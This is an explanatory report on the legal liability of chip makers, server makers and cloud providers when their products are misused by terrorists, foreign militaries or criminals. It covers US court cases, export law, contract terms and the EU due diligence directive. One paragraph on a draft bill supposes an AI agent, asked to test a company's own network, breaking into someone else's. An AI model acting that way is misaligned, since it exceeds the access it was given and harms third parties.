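The usual claim is negligence. The victim must show that the supplier owed them a duty, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the injury. Companies have a general duty not to hurt people through their own carelessness, but American courts rarely require them to protect strangers from other people's crimes. One exception is negligent entrustment, in which a seller supplies a dangerous product to someone it has reason to think will misuse it. For example, a dealer who sells a rifle to a man he knows has just threatened a neighbour can be liable if the man shoots the neighbour.

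To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the supplier's carelessness (cause in fact) and that the link between the two is not too remote (proximate cause). A third party's deliberate crime often makes the link too remote, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the supplier's conduct careless. The rifle dealer therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the buyer.

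The victim can also claim that the supplier aided and abetted the wrongdoer. The wrongdoer's crime does not defeat this claim, because the supplier is accused of taking part in it. But carelessness is no longer enough, and the victim has to prove that the supplier knowingly gave substantial assistance.

### Selling to people who will misuse the goods

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in the name of the Islamic State. Relatives of one of the dead sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets American victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They said the companies knew the group recruited and raised money on their platforms and did too little to stop it.

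In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. The Court held that aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and these companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user. The relatives had shown no particular link between the platforms and the nightclub attack. The Court also found no general duty to cut off customers who use a service for wrongdoing, and compared the platforms to phone companies, which are not liable for what criminals say on the phone.

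The Court said that a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would amount to taking part. As an example, it cited a 1943 decision about a drug company that kept mailing morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond any normal practice. An order for 2,000 AI servers from a buyer with no building to put them in looks a little like the doctor's orders. But morphine was a tightly controlled drug with a well-known illegal market, while most AI servers go to ordinary businesses.

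The Antiterrorism Act itself will seldom help the victims of diverted chips. One court required plaintiffs to show, among other things, an attack by a foreign terrorist organisation (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2025). The Russian and Chinese armies are not on the American government's list of such organisations.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied similar reasoning to physical goods. Mexico had sued several gun makers in 2021, including Beretta, Colt and Glock, over guns smuggled to drug cartels. A 2005 federal law shields gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, unless they knowingly broke a law on gun sales and that caused the harm. Mexico therefore argued that the makers had aided dealers who sold illegally to traffickers.

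The Court unanimously rejected this. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and most makers sold to distributors, not dealers. Failing to supervise dealers more closely did not amount to taking part in their crimes. The makers' lawyer, quoted in Fortune (2025), welcomed the finding that they were not responsible for "criminals misusing that product".

No special law shields chip makers, but the reasoning about assistance applies to them too. A chip designer that knows only that smugglers get some of its chips is in much the same position as the gun makers. Its position is weaker if it keeps filling a buyer's orders after officials have asked about that buyer, because a victim could then point to particular sales.

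Cox Communications, an American internet provider, did have specific warnings. Music companies sent it more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement by its subscribers, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online to protect its revenue while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

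On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that Cox had done neither, because internet access has substantial lawful uses. The justices all agreed on the result, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor wanted to keep other forms of liability for helping infringers.

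*Cox* is a copyright case, so it doesn't decide who is liable for fraud or hacking, though the law firm Knobbe Martens sees potential implications for social media and generative AI services. If courts applied the same test to cloud computing, a provider could ignore complaints about a customer without becoming liable for what the customer did. "Bulletproof" hosting companies, which sell server space to criminals and advertise that they ignore complaints, would still be liable.

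### Abuses by foreign governments

The most direct legal route for victims of foreign governments closed in June 2026. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, had sued the network equipment maker Cisco, alleging that it built surveillance technology that let the Chinese authorities identify and arrest them. They relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. An appeals court had allowed the case to go ahead.

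In *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, and eight to one that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting (FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*). The majority reasoned that, under the separation of powers, creating a right to sue is a job for Congress. Justice Sotomayor objected that the decision severely limits, and may end, lawsuits over American companies' complicity in crimes such as torture and genocide (Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe*).

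The ruling makes the supplier's knowledge irrelevant to these claims. Suppose an American company sold AI servers to a secret police force, knowing that the police would use them to find members of a banned church. The church members could not sue the company under either statute for aiding violations of international law, however strong their evidence. They could still try a negligence claim under US state law, or sue abroad.

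Victims have occasionally won abroad. In 2013 a Dutch court ordered Frans van Anraat, already in prison for supplying Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme, to pay €25,000 each to a group of people injured by mustard gas. His criminal conviction had established what he knew, and he had supplied so much of the chemical used to make the gas that his link to it was fairly clear. Few victims of diverted electronics have such clear evidence of what a supplier knew or of how its products are linked to their injuries.

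### American chips in Russian missiles

In December 2025 lawyers for five Ukrainians killed or injured by Russian missiles and drones sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Dallas. They sued under Texas law over the companies' conduct in the United States. According to The Texas Lawbook, they alleged in the complaint that government agencies, forensic investigators and the press had given the companies "extensive notice" that weapons programmes were getting their products.

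The companies had the cases moved to a federal court, where Judge Sidney Fitzwater heard their request for dismissal in May 2026. Curriden (2026) reports the arguments in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, said the plaintiffs had to show that the chips in the missiles came from these makers "and got there through misconduct". The plaintiffs wrote in their complaint that the weapons contained chips from many manufacturers, which he argued weakened the link to any one of them. He also said the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline, but their lawyers replied that war suspends it.

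Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law rules out state negligence claims. The judge rejected this argument on 1 July but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was the cause in fact of the injuries (Curriden's *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms* (2026)).

The first part of the ruling matters to other suppliers because, if federal export law displaced state law, no victim could bring such a claim. The Supreme Court had also taken a narrow view of this kind of defence that spring, when it reversed rulings that federal law barred negligence claims against a military contractor in Afghanistan (Alexander, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Preemption*). Fitzwater is a trial judge, though, so other courts need not follow his ruling.

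Causation is very hard to prove. The missile often destroys the chip. A recovered chip may show who made it, but not which distributor sold it or what that distributor failed to check. The companies and their distributors have the sales records that might show this, and plaintiffs generally can't demand them until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

Even perfect records might not be enough. Suppose careful screening would have stopped 80 per cent of the orders that ended up in Russia, but half of the buyers it stopped would have found the same part elsewhere. Careful screening would then have prevented 40 per cent of the attacks. A court asks whether care would more likely than not have prevented the particular attack that harmed the victim. Since the chance is only 40 per cent for each attack, every victim would lose.

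Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule in cases like this. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken DES, a harmful drug, seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills each mother had taken. This approach fits chips badly because nearly all of a chip maker's sales are harmless, whereas every DES maker sold the same harmful drug. A chip maker's market share also doesn't measure how carefully it screens buyers.

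A second group of Ukrainians has sued a company whose product they can connect to attacks more directly. In August 2026 seven civilians sued the network equipment maker Ubiquiti in New York for more than $75 million, alleging that Russian drone operators used its encrypted radio antennas (Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’*). Their law firm, DiCello Levitt, lists claims including negligent entrustment, public nuisance, defective design, and aiding and abetting assault and battery (*Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc*, 2026).

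The design claim would be relevant to chip makers if it got to trial. A plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. A company that can build location checks into its chips but chooses not to would have to explain why.

### Does a broken export rule help the victim?

If a driver breaks the speed limit and hits a pedestrian, many American courts treat the offence itself as negligence, a rule called negligence per se. The rule applies only if the injured person belongs to the group that the law protects and suffered the kind of harm that the law aims to prevent. Speed limits protect pedestrians from being hit by cars, so the pedestrian clearly meets both conditions.

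It is less clear whom export law protects. Congress wrote it to serve national security and foreign policy, and gave victims no right to sue under it. A judge could well conclude that it protects the United States, not a family in Kyiv. The family could reply that Congress's statement of policy mentions human rights, and that keeping chips out of Russian missiles has little purpose if it doesn't protect the people the missiles hit. This reply is reasonable, but a plaintiff would be unwise to depend on it.

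Export rules can play a more modest role as evidence of what a careful supplier does. The Texas plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Julian, told Judge Fitzwater that the rules require companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When the judge asked how anyone could know what ordinary care is, Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." BIS's published red flags would be a firmer standard than common sense, because the companies had them in writing before the sales.

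But many sales that lead to harm break no rule. American export controls did not cover most of the foreign parts that RUSI found in Russian weapons. A maker that sold one of the uncontrolled parts to a distributor in Hong Kong may have broken no rule, so the victim would have to show that the maker should have done more than the rules required. Obeying a regulation is usually evidence of care but not a complete defence.

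A fine for an export violation also does not show that a company knowingly helped anyone, because BIS can fine an exporter that did not know it needed a licence. Even "knowledge" in export law, which includes awareness of a high probability, is easier to prove than the culpable participation the Supreme Court required in *Taamneh*. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, because a company generally cannot deny in a civil case what it has admitted in a criminal one. Cadence's admissions about its sales to a Chinese military university would make it easier to prove what its staff knew, but nobody has publicly identified anyone those sales injured.

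### Suing a cloud provider

Suppose criminals rent a server from an American cloud provider and use it to break into a hospital. On Monday the hospital's staff trace the attack to the server and tell the provider. On Wednesday the criminals copy the patients' records and shut down the hospital's computers. The provider does nothing until Friday.

Causation is much easier to prove here than in the missile cases. The hospital's logs show which server the attack came from, and the provider's records show who was renting it. The criminals could have moved to another provider, but probably not by Wednesday without losing some of their access. The provider could also have stopped the attack by closing one account.

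Duty is harder to establish, because most courts would start from the rule that a business need not protect strangers from its customers. The hospital could compare the provider to someone who lends a car to a drunk and sits beside him as he drives, since the provider still owns and runs the machine. It could also claim aiding and abetting from Monday on, because by then the provider, unlike the companies in *Taamneh*, knew about a particular attack. The provider would reply that it did nothing special for the criminals and, citing *Cox*, that ignoring a complaint is not the same as wanting the crime to happen.

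The kind of loss also matters, because American negligence law often doesn't allow people to recover purely financial losses from a defendant they had no prior relationship with. That would defeat many claims by victims of online fraud and might limit what the hospital could recover. A patient harmed because the computers were down has a physical injury, but a less direct connection to the provider. If the customer had used the server to publish scams, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post would probably also help the provider.

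### What cloud contracts shift

Cloud companies also protect themselves by contract. Amazon's standard customer agreement makes customers responsible for what happens under their accounts and for complying with export law when using the service. If a third party sues over a customer's use of the service, the customer must cover Amazon's losses. Amazon's liability to a customer is generally limited to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Other large providers have similar terms.

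These terms cannot take away the hospital's rights, because the hospital never agreed to them. They only determine who ultimately pays. The cloud company can pass the bill to a bank whose employee misuses the bank's account, but a promise to pay from a front company using a stolen credit card is worthless. The clause therefore works best against the customers least likely to cause serious harm.

The agreement also forbids illegal use and lets Amazon suspend an account that breaks the rules. Victims sometimes argue that a company with the power to stop harm must use it. Courts have been reluctant to accept this argument, partly because a company could avoid the duty by removing that power from its contracts, which would leave everyone worse off.

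### The European directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their "chain of activities" and to act on what they find. The chain extends far back through a company's suppliers, but on the buyers' side it includes only business partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products for it or on its behalf.

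A server maker must therefore consider how a warehouse it hires treats its workers, but not what a data centre does with the servers. The directive doesn't cover a cloud provider's tenants either, because its downstream rules mention only products, not services.

The directive also exempts the distribution, transport and storage of products covered by the EU's dual-use regulation or by arms export controls, once a government has authorised their export. This spares companies from re-examining sales that a licensing officer has already approved. But the officer relies on what the exporter says, as Germany did with chemicals for Syria, and the exporter may learn more after the licence is granted.

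In early 2026 the EU narrowed its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and postponed their duties to July 2029. It also removed the EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue, so their right to sue now depends on each country's law. Either way, the directive will give little help to victims of misused chips.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

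Economists who study accident law have long argued that courts should put the cost of a harm on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply this principle to the companies in the chain from a chip to the harm done with it. They admit that people will often disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, its developer, the company that offers it, the platform that spread the answer and the person who believed it could each have prevented the harm at some cost.

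For deliberate misuse, they suggest the principle may place liability on the user, who chose to misuse the technology. Holding the user liable is fair but often useless, because the user may be a foreign army, an anonymous criminal or a company that has closed. Curl and Rozenshtein note that controls on compute become more valuable in such cases, because the government can reach the chip companies even when it can't reach the user.

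A supplier's cost of preventing harm depends largely on how it sells. Suppose a distributor takes a million small orders for microcontrollers a year, 100 of which will end up in weapons. Checking every order at $200 each costs $200 million. If the checks catch 80 of the 100, they are worth the money only if each diverted order would have caused more than $2.5 million of harm. Now suppose a server maker takes 1,000 large orders from first-time buyers, 50 of which are diversions, and spends $20,000 checking each order. It catches 40 for $20 million, or $500,000 each. Supplier liability therefore suits AI servers better than ordinary electronics, although this calculation leaves out buyers who are caught and then find another seller.

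The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would instead make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If a company asked an AI agent to test its own network and the agent broke into someone else's, the developer could have to pay. Because developers can test and retrain their models, they can probably prevent accidents like this at the lowest cost. If a fraud ring asked a model to write scam messages and it did, whether the clause applied would depend on whether the developer's or the user's intentions count. Transformer's summary does not mention liability for chip suppliers.

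The main objection to making suppliers further up the chain liable is that they know too little to be selective. Curl and Rozenshtein call rules on chips among the bluntest available, because a chip is an input to everything and its seller cannot tell medical research from weapons work. A chip maker that might have to pay for every crime committed with its products could only raise prices or refuse whole groups of customers. Sellers sometimes refuse customers this broadly already. American companies that supplied restricted Chinese firms also dropped Chinese customers that no rule restricted. Customers who seemed suspicious would lose access first, though most of them are honest.

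Curl and Rozenshtein add that rules further down the chain can be more precise but require monitoring how people use AI, which is difficult at scale. A cloud provider is in between, since it can respond to a complaint about one customer much better than it can look for crimes.

The objection is much weaker when the harm comes from who gets the compute, because the seller can investigate a buyer before shipping. But lawsuits also help least in these cases, because when an army gets stronger, there may be no identifiable victim who could sue until a war starts.
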